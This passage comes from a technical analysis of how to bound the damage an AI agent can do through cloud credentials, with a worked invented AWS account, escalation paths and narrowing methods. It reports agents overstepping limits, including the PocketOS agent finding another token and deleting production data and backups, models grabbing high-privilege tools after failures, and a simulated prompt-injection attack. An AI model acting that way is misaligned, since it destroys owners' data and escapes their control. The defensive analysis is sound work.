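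AWS intended the role for development and testing, where broad permissions save time. Such permissions are reasonable if the test account contains nothing valuable and the team replaces the role before production. But once the agent works, the team may see no reason to revisit its permissions.

AWS now recommends a newer command-line tool for new projects, and its documentation for that tool has carried a similar warning that the automatically created policies are unsuitable for production. As of December 2026, the execution role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* does not include access to agent memory, code interpreters or other agents. It allows the use of any foundation model and, for agents packaged as containers, still allows reading every container image in the account's Region. AWS's example of a narrower policy for production allows access to one image repository and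 two named models.

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Zenity disclosed that a default AgentCore role had given access to other agents in the same account and Region. It adds that AWS does not regard this access as a vulnerability and had since narrowed the role.

### The reporting task and its excess

In the invented account, the analyst can now subtract the intended use of `report-agent` from its full reach, *F*, which includes the access gained through `report-export`.

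| | Task needs | Full reach | Beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to read | 90,000 | 585,000 | 495,000 |
| Objects to overwrite | 12,000 | 105,000 | 93,000 |
| Objects to delete | 0 | 105,000 | 105,000 |

The agent is meant to write to a bucket of 12,000 objects, but its credential lets it overwrite 105,000, almost nine times as many. The extra objects are 90,000 orders, which the agent should only read, and 3,000 payroll files, which it should not access at all.

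The policy on `report-agent` grants four actions (reading, writing, updating a function and invoking it), and the task needs only the first two. Half of the permissions are therefore excessive when counted by action, compared with 89% of the objects the agent can overwrite.

The choice of method also affects which excess the analyst finds. Suppose 90 days of logs show only the intended reads and writes, and the agent's code has one tool for reading objects and another for writing them, with the model choosing the bucket. AWS's unused-access findings, which list unused services and actions, and a code analysis that counts actions would then give these results:

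| Access beyond the task | Unused-access findings | Code analysis | Declared task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating and invoking `report-export` | found | found | found |
| Overwriting `sales-orders` | missed | missed | found |
| Reading `sales-archive` | missed | missed | found |
| Reading or destroying payroll files through `report-export` | missed | missed | found, if compared with *F* |

The logs and the code both show that the agent needs to read and write, but neither method reveals that it can do so in the wrong buckets. Both methods do reveal the unused permission to update `report-export`, through which the agent can reach the payroll files, but this permission would look no more urgent than any other entry in a list of unused actions.

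The 12,000 reports are also at some risk, even though they lie within the intended use. Permission to write includes permission to replace existing objects, so an agent that can write a new report can also overwrite every old one. Comparing the reach with this declaration will not reveal the problem, because the declaration permits overwriting. The owner would have to state the need more precisely, as creating new reports without changing existing ones.

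## What the reach proves about the worst case of one action

The full reach of `report-agent`, which can destroy 105,000 objects, sets an upper limit on the damage its next action can do, whatever the language model chooses. An operator can't tell from the reach what that action will be, because the model chooses it while running, perhaps after reading text that somebody planted to mislead it.

### The argument

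The argument has two premises:

1. An action affects a resource only through requests that a service authorises.
2. Every authorised request that the action can bring about lies within the full reach, *F*.

It follows that no action can do more harm than the worst sequence of requests from *F*. To write this down, let *R*(*x*) be the set of authorised requests that an action *x* brings about, including any that other identities make as a result. For a set of requests *S*, let *W*(*S*) be the greatest loss that anyone could cause using only requests in *S*, in any order and as often as they like. A larger set offers more options, so adding requests to *S* can never reduce *W*. Therefore:

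loss(*x*) ≤ *W*(*R*(*x*)) ≤ *W*(*F*)

The first step uses the first premise, and the second step uses the second.

This formula does not include the agent's goals or instructions. That is useful because misleading text can come from many places. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on protecting coding agents from planted instructions, lists project documentation, automatically loaded instruction files, source code comments and test output. None of these adds a request to *F*. The agent's intentions did not matter at PocketOS either. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's interface treated the agent's deletion exactly as it would have treated one from an automated build job.

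The value of *W*(*F*) depends on what the analyst counts as a loss. In the invented account, it is 105,000 when counting objects destroyed and 585,000 when counting objects disclosed. The storage bill has no limit because the policies determine which requests succeed, not how many the agent makes.

The loss also depends on whether the backups lie outside the agent's reach. Jarmak notes that the PocketOS backups were within it. Railway later recovered the data, so counting only permanently lost records would put the damage at zero, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental database of AI incidents, reports a 30-hour outage.

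### How much a single action can do

*W*(*F*) is the same for every action, so it can be far above the worst case of a particular action. If the analyst knows which requests an action can make, *W*(*R*(*x*)) gives a tighter limit.

The worst case of a single S3 call is easy to work out. A write replaces at most one existing object. According to AWS's *DeleteObjects*, a batch deletion can remove up to 1,000 objects from one bucket. S3 checks permissions separately for each object, so if a batch includes some objects that the caller may not delete, S3 still deletes the others.

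`report-agent` cannot delete anything as itself, but `export-role` can. To clear the orders, reports and payroll buckets, code running as `export-role` would need:

90 + 12 + 3 = 105 requests

A few lines of code can send every request in the reach. The code has to name each object, but it may be able to get the names by listing the buckets or by guessing, so a cautious analyst assumes that it can.

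| One action | Most objects it can destroy |
|---|---|
| A write by `report-agent` | 1 |
| A batch deletion by `report-agent` | 0 |
| A batch deletion by `export-role` | 1,000 |
| Replacing the code of `report-export` | 0 |
| Running `report-export` with the new code | 105,000 |
| A shell command, if the agent has a tool for running them | 105,000 |

Limiting what each call can do may not limit the damage that several calls can do together. Replacing the function's code destroys no objects, and running the function takes only one request from the agent, but together these two steps can empty three buckets. An analyst judging whether a call is safe therefore also has to consider what it makes possible afterwards.

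A shell command can contain a whole program, including one that replaces the function's code and then runs it, so no limit below *W*(*F*) holds for shell commands in general. *Authority Is Not a String* describes running shell commands as the broadest effect a coding agent's tools can have, because an unrestricted command can use the network, read secrets and install software with all the user's privileges. According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the PocketOS agent sent its deletion request with a shell command that ran curl.

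Some commands could have a much tighter limit if the operating system enforced it. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command gives the program `cp` two file names. To open whatever files the user might name, `cp` has to run with access to all the user's files. In the second, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`. Unix still runs `cat` with the user's full access, but `cat` doesn't need it. If `cat` had only the two open files, the worst it could do would be to write the wrong contents to `bar.txt`.

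### Access outside the cloud's policies

The bound fails if the agent has access that the analyst left out of *F*. The simplest case is another credential, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found. If nobody has searched the machine for credentials, the result bounds what one credential can do, but not what the agent can do.

Many databases have their own users and permissions. Suppose an agent can read a stored secret containing a database password. In the cloud policies, this is only permission to read one item, but with the password the agent may be able to delete every table, and the cloud provider never evaluates those requests. The analyst has to find out what that database user is allowed to do and add it to *F*.

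Some services don't check who is calling. An internal administration page, for example, may accept commands from any machine on the company's network. An agent on that network can then cause an effect that no service has authorised, which makes the first premise false. The analyst can repair the argument by treating such a service as authorising everybody who can connect to it.

Network access also affects how much harm the agent can do by reading data. Under the cloud policies, the agent can read the payroll files through `report-export`, and it may need only an internet connection to send copies to a stranger. Unless the network blocks outgoing traffic, the analyst should assume that the agent can publish anything it can read.

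Even within the cloud's own policies, a value the caller chooses can change what a policy allows. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) gives an example from AWS IoT Core, a service that passes messages between connected devices. Devices send messages to named topics, and each device chooses an identifier when it connects. The example policy lets a device subscribe to `/` followed by its identifier, and receive any message on a topic it has subscribed to. The policy forbids the identifier `private` to protect the topic `/private`.

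A device can bypass this restriction by connecting with `#` as its identifier. The policy then allows it to subscribe to `/#`. AWS's policy check treats `#` as an ordinary character, but the messaging system treats it as a wildcard, so the device also receives the messages on `/private`. To detect this, the analyst has to treat the identifier as an unknown and include both sets of wildcard rules in the formula.

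Finally, the argument assumes that services enforce their policies correctly and that no information leaks through hidden channels, such as the timing of requests. Miller's thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), which develops the ideas in his paper with Shapiro, explicitly excludes hidden channels from its analysis.

### Policies that change after the calculation

Suppose an analyst calculates the reach at noon, and ten minutes later an administrator lets `export-role` assume a finance department role. AWS applies the policies in force at the time of each request, so a function that runs at 12:15 can exceed the noon bound. *F* covers changes the agent could make itself, but it cannot cover those made by other people.

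The numbers can also become out of date without any policy change. If the company adds 20,000 orders, the agent can destroy 125,000 objects.

In *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, Gheorghiu (2026) asks which statements would remain true whatever rules people added later. In one example, the organisers of a conference will choose Alice, Bob or Carol as chair. Before they choose, they want to prove that the chair will not review his or her own paper.

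Gheorghiu treats a policy as a set of rules from which a program can derive facts. An extension of policy *P* contains all the rules in *P* and possibly more. The statement "if A, then B" is a robust property of *P* if B holds in every extension where A holds. To test this without checking infinitely many extensions, a program can add A to the current rules as a temporary assumption and search for a proof of B. If it finds one, it doesn't need to repeat the check when the policy gains rules.

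It would be hard to apply this directly to a cloud account, for three reasons:

- Gheorghiu assumes that nobody removes a rule, whereas an administrator can delete a denial at any time.
- In the model, new rules never cancel a fact that already holds. In AWS, a new deny statement can cancel access that another statement grants.
- A proof that something must never happen means that any extension allowing it would contradict the existing rules so badly that every fact would follow. AWS does not check for such contradictions and would simply grant the access.

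Gheorghiu has not yet implemented the method and names a prototype as the next step. An analyst can still ask the same question about AWS policies by hand, because an explicit denial overrides any allow statement that somebody adds later. In the invented account, some limits would survive new allow statements and others would not:

| True today | Reason | Could new allow statements change it? |
|---|---|---|
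| `report-agent` cannot read payroll files as itself | Its own policy denies it | No |
| `report-agent` cannot delete orders as itself | No statement allows it | Yes, a single statement could |
| `export-role` cannot take on another role | No statement allows it | Yes |
| The agent cannot destroy archive objects through any identity | The organisation policy denies it to both roles | Yes, but only through an identity that the policy does not cover |

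The last limit doesn't fully protect the archive, because the organisation policy applies only to principals, not buckets. If administrators let `export-role` assume a role in an account outside that policy, and the archive's bucket policy let that role delete objects, the agent could destroy the archive. A resource control policy would block this because it applies to the bucket, whoever makes the request.

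### Effects through other people and programs

Suppose the company adds a billing program that reads `sales-orders` every night and sends invoices. If the agent changes the amount in one order, a customer gets a wrong invoice. The agent has no permission to send invoices and cannot act as the billing program, so sending an invoice is outside *F*. But the agent's write caused the wrong invoice, which breaks the second premise.

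In Miller's terms, the agent has authority to cause the wrong invoice to be sent, without permission to send it. In Nicol's mailing-list discussion *Permity* (2026), Alan Karp shows how reviewing permissions alone can mislead. A web server shows the contents of its home page file to every visitor, even if only the server and its administrator have permission to read the file. Someone who checked only those permissions might think the file was a safe place for secrets.

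Karp adds that a program's authority can change while its permissions stay the same, because authority depends on how other programs behave. If the billing program starts requiring a person to confirm every changed amount, the agent loses some authority even though nobody has edited a policy.

Miller compares several ways to find out what a program could eventually affect:

| What the analyst works out | How hard, according to Miller | Does "no" rule out indirect effects? |
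|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | Trivial | No |
| Widest authority that the arrangement of permissions allows | Easy | Yes |
| The same, reduced by what is known about some programs' behaviour | "Interesting" | Yes |
| Exact eventual authority | Intractable | Yes |

The exact authority lies within the behaviour-based bound, which lies within the widest bound. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these ideas for a small programming language. The full reach calculated for the invented account includes programs the agent can control but leaves out independent programs that read its output. It can therefore be smaller than the widest authority, and it does not rule out effects such as the wrong invoice.

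Knowing how a program behaves can also make a bound much tighter. Suppose an agent's only permission is to invoke a function that reads the orders and returns monthly totals. The agent's own permissions include no access to orders. An analyst who also looks at the function's permissions would conclude that the agent might read all 90,000 orders, because the function can. Someone who has checked the code knows that the agent gets only the totals, but has to repeat the check whenever the function changes.

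Influence can pass through several parties. In the smart building that Ceragioli and colleagues use as a test case, a badge reader sends a code to a checking service, which tells a lock to open. The lock activates a presence sensor, which turns on a light. The badge reader can therefore affect the light without permission to send it messages. Their program uses an SMT solver to work out which devices could pass messages to each other, then searches the resulting graph for unwanted connections.

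*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* applies a similar idea to AI agents. It covers composition, where an agent's reach depends partly on what other agents do under its influence, and gatekeeping, where an agent controls access it doesn't have itself. In one example, an agent wants a release approved but can't approve it itself. It writes the supporting evidence that a second agent reads before making the decision.

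The paper represents these influences as a graph. An arrow runs from agent *U* to agent *V* if *U* can write something that *V* can read, or if the two can communicate directly, provided that a score for the possible influence reaches a chosen threshold. If *A*(*V*) is the set of actions assigned to *V*, the "effective autonomy" of *U* is:

⋃ { *A*(*V*) : *V* = *U*, or a path of arrows leads from *U* to *V* }

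This assumes the worst about every path, as a bound should, but the threshold can remove real influence. In the same example, the second agent also writes its decision where the first can read it. That link scores about 0.014, below the threshold of about 0.219, so the graph omits it. A bound requires a threshold of zero, which keeps every link.

The score is also a poor guide to harm. It combines the sensitivity of the agents' resources with how far apart they are in the company's structure, but doesn't distinguish reading a file from deleting it. The paper acknowledges this, and that the model ignores time and delays in withdrawing access.

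The graph contains only agents, but people and ordinary programs also act on what an agent writes. Adding everyone who reads the sales reports, and everyone those readers can influence, could soon bring most of the company within the bound. A more practical approach is to use the full reach as a limit on direct damage, then list the people and programs that read what the agent can write and consider what each would do with false data.

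### Whether a worst case is too pessimistic

This kind of bound treats every shell command as potentially destructive. A command that lists the files in a folder gets the same limit of 105,000 objects as one that deletes everything. Miller accepts that a bound can be too wide to be useful, because people who rely on it will reject many safe arrangements.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a case that seems to support the complaint. Three developers had turned off the approval step for their coding agents because it slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials that could reach production databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. The developers had recently created these scratch tables and meant to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing. The paper offers the case as an illustration and does not claim that such cases are common.

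Anyone who looked at those commands and knew what the tables were for would have predicted the effect correctly. A worst-case calculation would have listed every table the credentials could delete. The prediction was clearly more useful for deciding whether to run those two commands.

But the prediction is weak evidence about the next command. The same agents could have deleted a table that mattered, and the paper points out that another task might have had a different result. The person predicting can also make the same mistake as the agent. A reviewer who guessed, like the PocketOS agent, that only the test environment was at risk would have approved the deletion.

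Rare mistakes also add up. Suppose each shell command has a one in 100,000 chance of destroying all 105,000 objects. The average loss is then about one object per command, which sounds minor. But if the chance is independent for each command, the probability of at least one such disaster in 10,000 commands is:

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Nobody knows the true chance for a particular agent, and it could rise sharply if somebody plants hostile instructions, but the bound of 105,000 doesn't depend on that chance.

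Predictions are better for choosing between commands, and bounds are better for choosing which credential to give an agent and what its backups must cover. An approval rule can use both. An operator can allow an action without predicting its effect if it can replace only one unimportant object, but if it could destroy 105,000 objects, the company's data depends on somebody judging each command correctly.

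## Checking and narrowing the credential before the agent acts

The reporting agent can destroy 105,000 objects, although its task only involves writing to a bucket that holds 12,000. The company can reduce the number at risk by giving the agent a narrower credential before it starts. The company then has to repeat the calculation, because a change that looks restrictive may leave the agent another way to destroy the same objects.

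### When to calculate the reach

The best time to first compute effective reach is when a program issues the credential, before the agent receives it. No work depends on the credential's access yet, so narrowing it disrupts nobody.

The result holds until something it depends on changes. Edits to the role's policy or to an organisation policy are obvious cases. Changes that are easier to miss include a new policy on a bucket that had none, a different execution role for a function, or a second credential left on the agent's machine.

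The company should also repeat the check just before any action that could cause a serious loss, because the stored result may be out of date. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent's authority can become outdated even if nobody edits a policy. The user may change the instructions, or the task may finish while the credential still works. A call that was reasonable as the first step of a task may not be reasonable as the fiftieth. In these cases the intended use, *I*, has changed while the full reach, *F*, has not, so the analyst has to compare them again.

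### What to store, and how long the check takes

To avoid recalculating everything each time, the analyst can store each identity's effective permissions with a fingerprint of the policies that determine them, a short string that changes whenever the policy text does. If someone edits the policy on `export-role`, the analyst recalculates only that identity's permissions and the paths through it. The fingerprint has to cover the list of policies as well as their text, or the analyst will miss a newly added policy.

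If an edit only removes access, the earlier upper limit stays valid and the agent can keep working. A solver can confirm this by comparing the combined policies before and after the edit. Comparing only the edited policy can miss access that the edit adds. Suppose one policy on a role allows reading payroll, and a second allows reading orders but denies payroll. Deleting the second policy removes the denial, so the role can now read payroll, even though the deleted policy granted access only to orders.

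Most solver checks take less than half a second, but collecting policies and tracing escalation paths can take minutes in a large organisation. It makes sense to do that slower work in the background. Just before a high-stakes action, a program can fetch the policies on the identities and resources involved, compare their fingerprints with the earlier ones, and run the solver only if something has changed.

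### When the answer is "unknown"

The solver may run out of time, the collector may lack permission to read a policy, or a service may not publish its policies. In each case, the analyst should count the access as possible. If the owner can accept the higher figure, nobody needs to find the exact one.

If the figure is too high, the analyst can try a second solver, which may succeed where the first failed, or ask about one bucket instead of all of them. It is often quicker to restrict the agent so that the unknown doesn't matter. For example, if the collector can't read a bucket's policy, an administrator can explicitly deny the agent every storage request outside the two buckets it needs, and AWS will enforce that denial whatever the unread policy grants. The denial covers only requests the agent makes as itself, so the analyst still has to check any other identities it can act through.

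### Proceeding, narrowing or asking

The decision also requires the owner to set a maximum acceptable loss in advance, such as the number of objects the company could restore from backups in a day.

1. Check that the effective permissions, *E*, include everything in *I*. If they don't, the agent can't finish the task, so ask the owner whether to grant the missing access or change the task.
2. Check that *F* contains nothing outside *I*. If it does, narrow the credential and go back to step 1. If nobody can remove the excess, ask the owner.
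3. Compare the worst loss possible within *F* with the accepted loss. Proceed if it is no higher. Otherwise, ask the owner to improve the backups, change the task or accept the risk.

Some excess access is harmless and may not be worth removing. The owner can add it to *I*, which records the decision.

An agent that lacks some access can also look for another way to do the task before anyone grants more. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, express this as a search for a plan π that is good enough for the goal and satisfies

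*A*(π) ⊆ *G*

where *A*(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and *G* is the set the agent has. In their example, an agent can prepare a report by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, but the task doesn't require any of the extra ones. If no plan fits, the agent can propose a limited increase in access, offer a reduced result or ask for clarification.

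A bare "Allow this action?" prompt gives the person deciding little information. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its target and arguments, the kinds of data involved, and which earlier content influenced the request. The person should be able to approve the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* adds that the system that issues credentials should provide this explanation, because hostile text may have shaped the agent's own account.

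The most useful line in the approval prompt can come from the reach calculation. If the reporting agent needs the archive for its January comparison, the prompt can show that approval would let the agent read 480,000 more objects but not overwrite any more than it already can.

### Narrowing with a session policy

A session policy can narrow the credential without changing the role, because the session gets only the permissions that both the role's policy and the session policy allow. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives the example of a session that can read and write objects in one bucket but not delete them. The administrator doesn't have to create a second role for this.

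For the invented account, the session policy can simply repeat the intended use:

```
session = (a = read AND r matches sales-orders/*)
          OR (a = write AND r matches sales-reports/*)

E_new   = role AND org AND session
```

The solver then repeats two searches and finds no request in `E_new` that is outside *I*, and none in *I* that is outside `E_new`, so the session allows exactly what the task needs. The session no longer allows updating or invoking `report-export`, so the agent cannot act as `export-role`, and the session's full reach is also *I*.

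| | Original credential | With the session policy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the agent can read | 585,000 | 90,000 |
| Objects it can overwrite | 105,000 | 12,000 |
| Objects it can delete | 105,000 | 0 |
| Other identities it can act as | `export-role` | none |

Restricting only the buckets would have left the total at 105,000. The session policy would still have allowed the agent to update and invoke the function, and AWS doesn't apply that policy to code that runs as `export-role`.

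The remaining 12,000 objects are existing reports. Turning on object versioning would protect them, because this session has no permission to delete the earlier copies.

A session policy also limits the effect of later mistakes. If an administrator adds delete permission to `report-agent` after the session starts, this session still can't delete anything. A bucket policy that names the session directly could bypass this limit, unless the session policy explicitly denies everything outside the task.

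The narrower session helps only if the agent can't get the wider one, so a trusted program outside the agent's environment has to request the narrower session. On AgentCore, where any code in the agent's virtual machine can get the execution role's credentials, the execution role has to be narrow. Older sessions also keep their access until they expire or someone blocks them. If an earlier session replaced the code of `report-export`, the new code will run the next time anyone invokes the function, so the company should check the code as well as the policies.

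AWS's *AssumeRole* limits a session policy to 2,048 characters, although a program can also attach up to ten policies stored in the account. For policies that are too long, AWS suggests removing statement labels and shortening names with wildcards. Wildcards need care here, because replacing the two bucket names with `sales-*` would let the agent write to `sales-orders` again.

### Boundaries and short lifetimes

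A permissions boundary applies until an administrator changes it, so it suits limits that don't depend on the task, such as preventing a reporting agent from managing users.

Boundaries can also limit roles that an agent creates. An agent that deploys software may have to create a role for each new program. The agent's session policy doesn't apply to those roles, which may outlast the session. For temporary delegated access, AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes using a policy to limit the session and a boundary to limit any roles created or managed through it. The agent's permissions must then allow it to create roles only with that boundary attached.

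A short lifetime reduces the time in which a thief can use a stolen credential or an agent can misuse access left over from a finished task. It does much less to limit a single action, because the 105 requests that could empty three buckets with the original credential could be sent within almost any useful session. Zhou and Zhang also point out that revoking a credential doesn't cancel a request that a service has already accepted or recall data that the agent has already sent.

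### Predicting the permissions a task needs

Someone has to write down the intended use before a program can turn it into a session policy, and doing so for every task takes time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, published in September 2026, tests whether a small language model can predict the intended use from the task description. The test used 600 office tasks from six departments of an imaginary company. Each task had a list of the permissions it needed, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The model trained on 500 tasks and was scored on the other 100.

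The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The department's fixed limit includes it.
- The model predicts that the task needs it.
- It doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests.

The evaluation weights each permission by risk. Four high-risk permissions count three points each, eight medium-risk ones two, and three low-risk ones one, so granting everything scores

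4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points

The department limits alone removed 8.65 points on average, or 27.9%. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

This measure also gives credit for removing permissions that a task needs, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. In the test, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. No setting met the standard set in advance, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and that at least 90% of granted permissions be correct, averaged over the 15 types.

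In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left 11% of tasks without access they needed, compared with 21% for the small model's predictions alone. But it gave 42% of tasks access they didn't need, compared with 23%.

The rule against forbidden combinations removed no further permissions after the model had made its predictions. As a fallback, with only the department limits in place, the rule blocked 28 of 90 legitimate data and analytics tasks. Every department's limit includes reading uploaded files, so the rule removed web access even from tasks that never read one. The paper proposes blocking a combination only when the agent tries to use both permissions, but does not test this.

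The permissions in the test are also coarse. For example, "read a database" doesn't specify which database. A similar system in the invented account might correctly allow reading and writing files and remove the permissions for `report-export`. The agent would then lose its route to the payroll data, but it could still overwrite 102,000 objects instead of 12,000. The paper similarly concludes from its own results that finer permissions would now help more than a better model.

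### Making access part of the agent's planning

The access an agent will need often isn't known in advance. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026) proposes giving an agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it borrow more temporarily. The owner limits what it may borrow, and the organisation's security staff specify combinations of permissions that no session may ever hold.

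Borrowed access uses up a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is:

cost = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

Each *w* is the power of one borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each *h* starts at 1 and is higher for an agent that has made many recent requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how many of three risky properties the session has: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send information out or change things. *s* is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third.

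In the paper's example, a coding agent has read public bug reports, which count as untrusted text. Reading the code then costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second risky property, so reading and writing together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent sees these prices before it chooses. In a simulation, it reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six at a rate slightly above 12, then returns both permissions. This costs 93 units, compared with 240 for borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start.

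In a second simulation, hostile text tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The ceiling stops it from publishing the code, even after it gives up its access, because the session keeps its risky properties until the system discards everything the agent has read. These results illustrate the design under chosen settings and are not evidence that real agents would behave this way. The paper also acknowledges that a budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but not the harm it does, since it can disclose a file in seconds. Irreversible actions therefore belong under the ceiling or need individual approval.

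The guarantees assume that the system issuing permissions controls every route the agent can use to act. In the invented account, the system might assign three units to updating `report-export`, treating it as an ordinary write, even though the update makes it possible to destroy 105,000 objects. The system would need the full reach of each permission to assign a sensible number of units.

### Whether agents respond to the price

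*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tests one part of the proposal and shares three authors with it. It runs eight models on the 544 scenarios from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), which found that agents often choose needlessly powerful tools. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

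The researchers labeled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In some runs they also told the model to use the least privilege necessary. Nothing enforced the labels. The table shows how often four of the models used a high-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and how often they finished without using a high-privilege tool.

| Model | Turned to one early: no label | With label | Label and instruction | Finished without one: no label | With label | Label and instruction |
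|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, tried all three ordinary tools once, then used a powerful one instead of retrying. Labels showing response times didn't have the same effect, so the privilege information mattered, not just the extra text. Newer models may respond differently, but even in the best result in the table, the model either did not finish or finished with a powerful tool in about a third of scenarios.

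Training can also change the preference. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the access a task needs, which reduced excess use by 6.99 percentage points in a test of 400 tasks. They conclude that such training adds a layer of protection but doesn't replace permission checks, and Parkinson and colleagues conclude the same about labels.

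### Policies at the tool gateway

Cloud policies control whether an agent can call a storage service, but they usually can't express a rule such as "refund no more than $500". A company can check such rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS made these checks available for its hosted agents in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Administrators write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, and the gateway applies them outside the agent's code.

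The gateway refuses every tool call unless a policy permits it, and a matching "forbid" policy overrides any permission. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, excluding limited editions. The customer's status comes from a login token, which the model can't alter. The quantity comes from the model's tool call, so the policy can restrict it but can't confirm that the customer asked for it.

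Cedar has no loops or stored state, which makes its policies easier to translate into formulas for a solver. AWS runs its analysis when somebody writes a policy with the help of a language model, and again when an administrator attaches policies to a gateway. It can find problems like these:

| What the analysis proves | Example |
|---|---|
| A policy can never permit anything | It requires the customer's status to be both gold and platinum |
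| A policy permits every request for an action | It accepts quantities of 100 or more, or below 100 |
| One policy cancels another | One permits gold customers' refunds below $100, and another forbids their refunds below $500 |
| An edit widens access | An exclusion for limited editions now applies only to orders above 200 items |

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source policy analysis tool that can also compare whole sets of policies. In its example, a developer splits one policy for a photo-sharing service into three that seem equivalent. The comparison shows that owners can no longer see their own private photos. AWS used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the tool translates policies into formulas correctly. If the analysis finds no violation of a rule, none exists, and any violation it reports is real.

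These proofs cover the gateway's decisions, not what a tool does afterwards. If a report-writing tool runs as a role that can write to every `sales-*` bucket, a bug could make it overwrite the orders even though the gateway checked the request correctly. The analyst therefore also has to calculate the reach of each tool's own credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar gap in which a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the agent's credential allows it to send mail in general. They suggest describing every effect a tool can have and comparing those effects with the user's permission before the tool runs.

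Because Cedar evaluates each request separately, a limit of $500 per refund doesn't stop an agent from making a hundred refunds of $499. Zhou and Zhang propose tracking limits on a whole task in a shared record. Each agent reserves part of the limit before acting, so two agents can't both use the last of it. None of these checks applies if the agent has a cloud credential and can call the service without going through the gateway.

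### Tasks that narrow access blocks

The evaluation of task-based scoping shows how much narrowing a credential can disrupt work. If 23 of 100 tasks lack a permission they need, either those tasks fail or someone has to handle 23 access requests. The paper argues that a security check does better to withhold a needed permission than to grant an unneeded one, because a missing permission gives an attacker nothing. It also describes an observe-only mode, which records what the system would have blocked. This mode lets people keep working but leaves the excess access in place.

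Proponents of elastic access prefer to ask the owner when the budget runs out, and to combine related requests. In their simulated attack, the owner gets a single request for 22 private repositories during a task that only requires summarising bug reports, which should be easy to recognise as wrong. Zhou and Zhang would let one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision. Both ideas should reduce the number of prompts, but neither source tests whether people then make better decisions.

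### Ambiguous and manipulated requests

A request to "sort out last month's sales figures" could mean reading them or correcting them. Surapani and colleagues warn that a system that derives permissions from such requests may misjudge the task, and that someone can manipulate a prompt to request more access than the user intended. According to the scoping evaluation, its own model would grant too much access if an attacker altered the task description. All 600 of its test tasks were legitimate, so its 84.4% result does not measure performance under attack.

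Its main answer is that the department limits and forbidden combinations don't depend on the text, so an attacker can't use the text to remove them. The model also makes its prediction before the agent starts work, so nothing the agent reads later can change it. Zhou and Zhang also propose separating information that helps an agent make a choice from authority to widen its access. If the user has approved Alice as a recipient, the agent can look up her address in a company directory, but an instruction in a document to copy Bob as well can't add him to the approved list.

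### Agents that see too little

An agent with narrow access may also plan badly. AWS's gateway hides any tool that its policies would always refuse, so the model can't try to use it. But if a refund tool is hidden, the agent can't tell the customer that a manager could approve the refund. Elastic least privilege instead shows the agent why the system refused a request, along with any cheaper alternative.

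An agent can also make riskier choices after a failure. In tests by Parkinson and colleagues, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8% of scenarios when every tool worked. When the first calls failed, it used one before trying all the ordinary tools in 57% of scenarios. The failures in these tests were temporary faults, not refusals, but the PocketOS agent also began looking for another credential after its first one didn't work. A company should therefore remove any other credentials the agent could find before narrowing the one it is meant to use.

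Zhou and Zhang suggest approving access in stages, starting with limited exploration, because choosing a plan may require less access than carrying it out. In the invented account, an agent that can't read old reports may not notice that it calculates revenue differently from last month. Read access to `sales-reports` would let it compare the two calculations. This would increase the number of objects it could read from 90,000 to 102,000, but the number it could overwrite would stay at 12,000.
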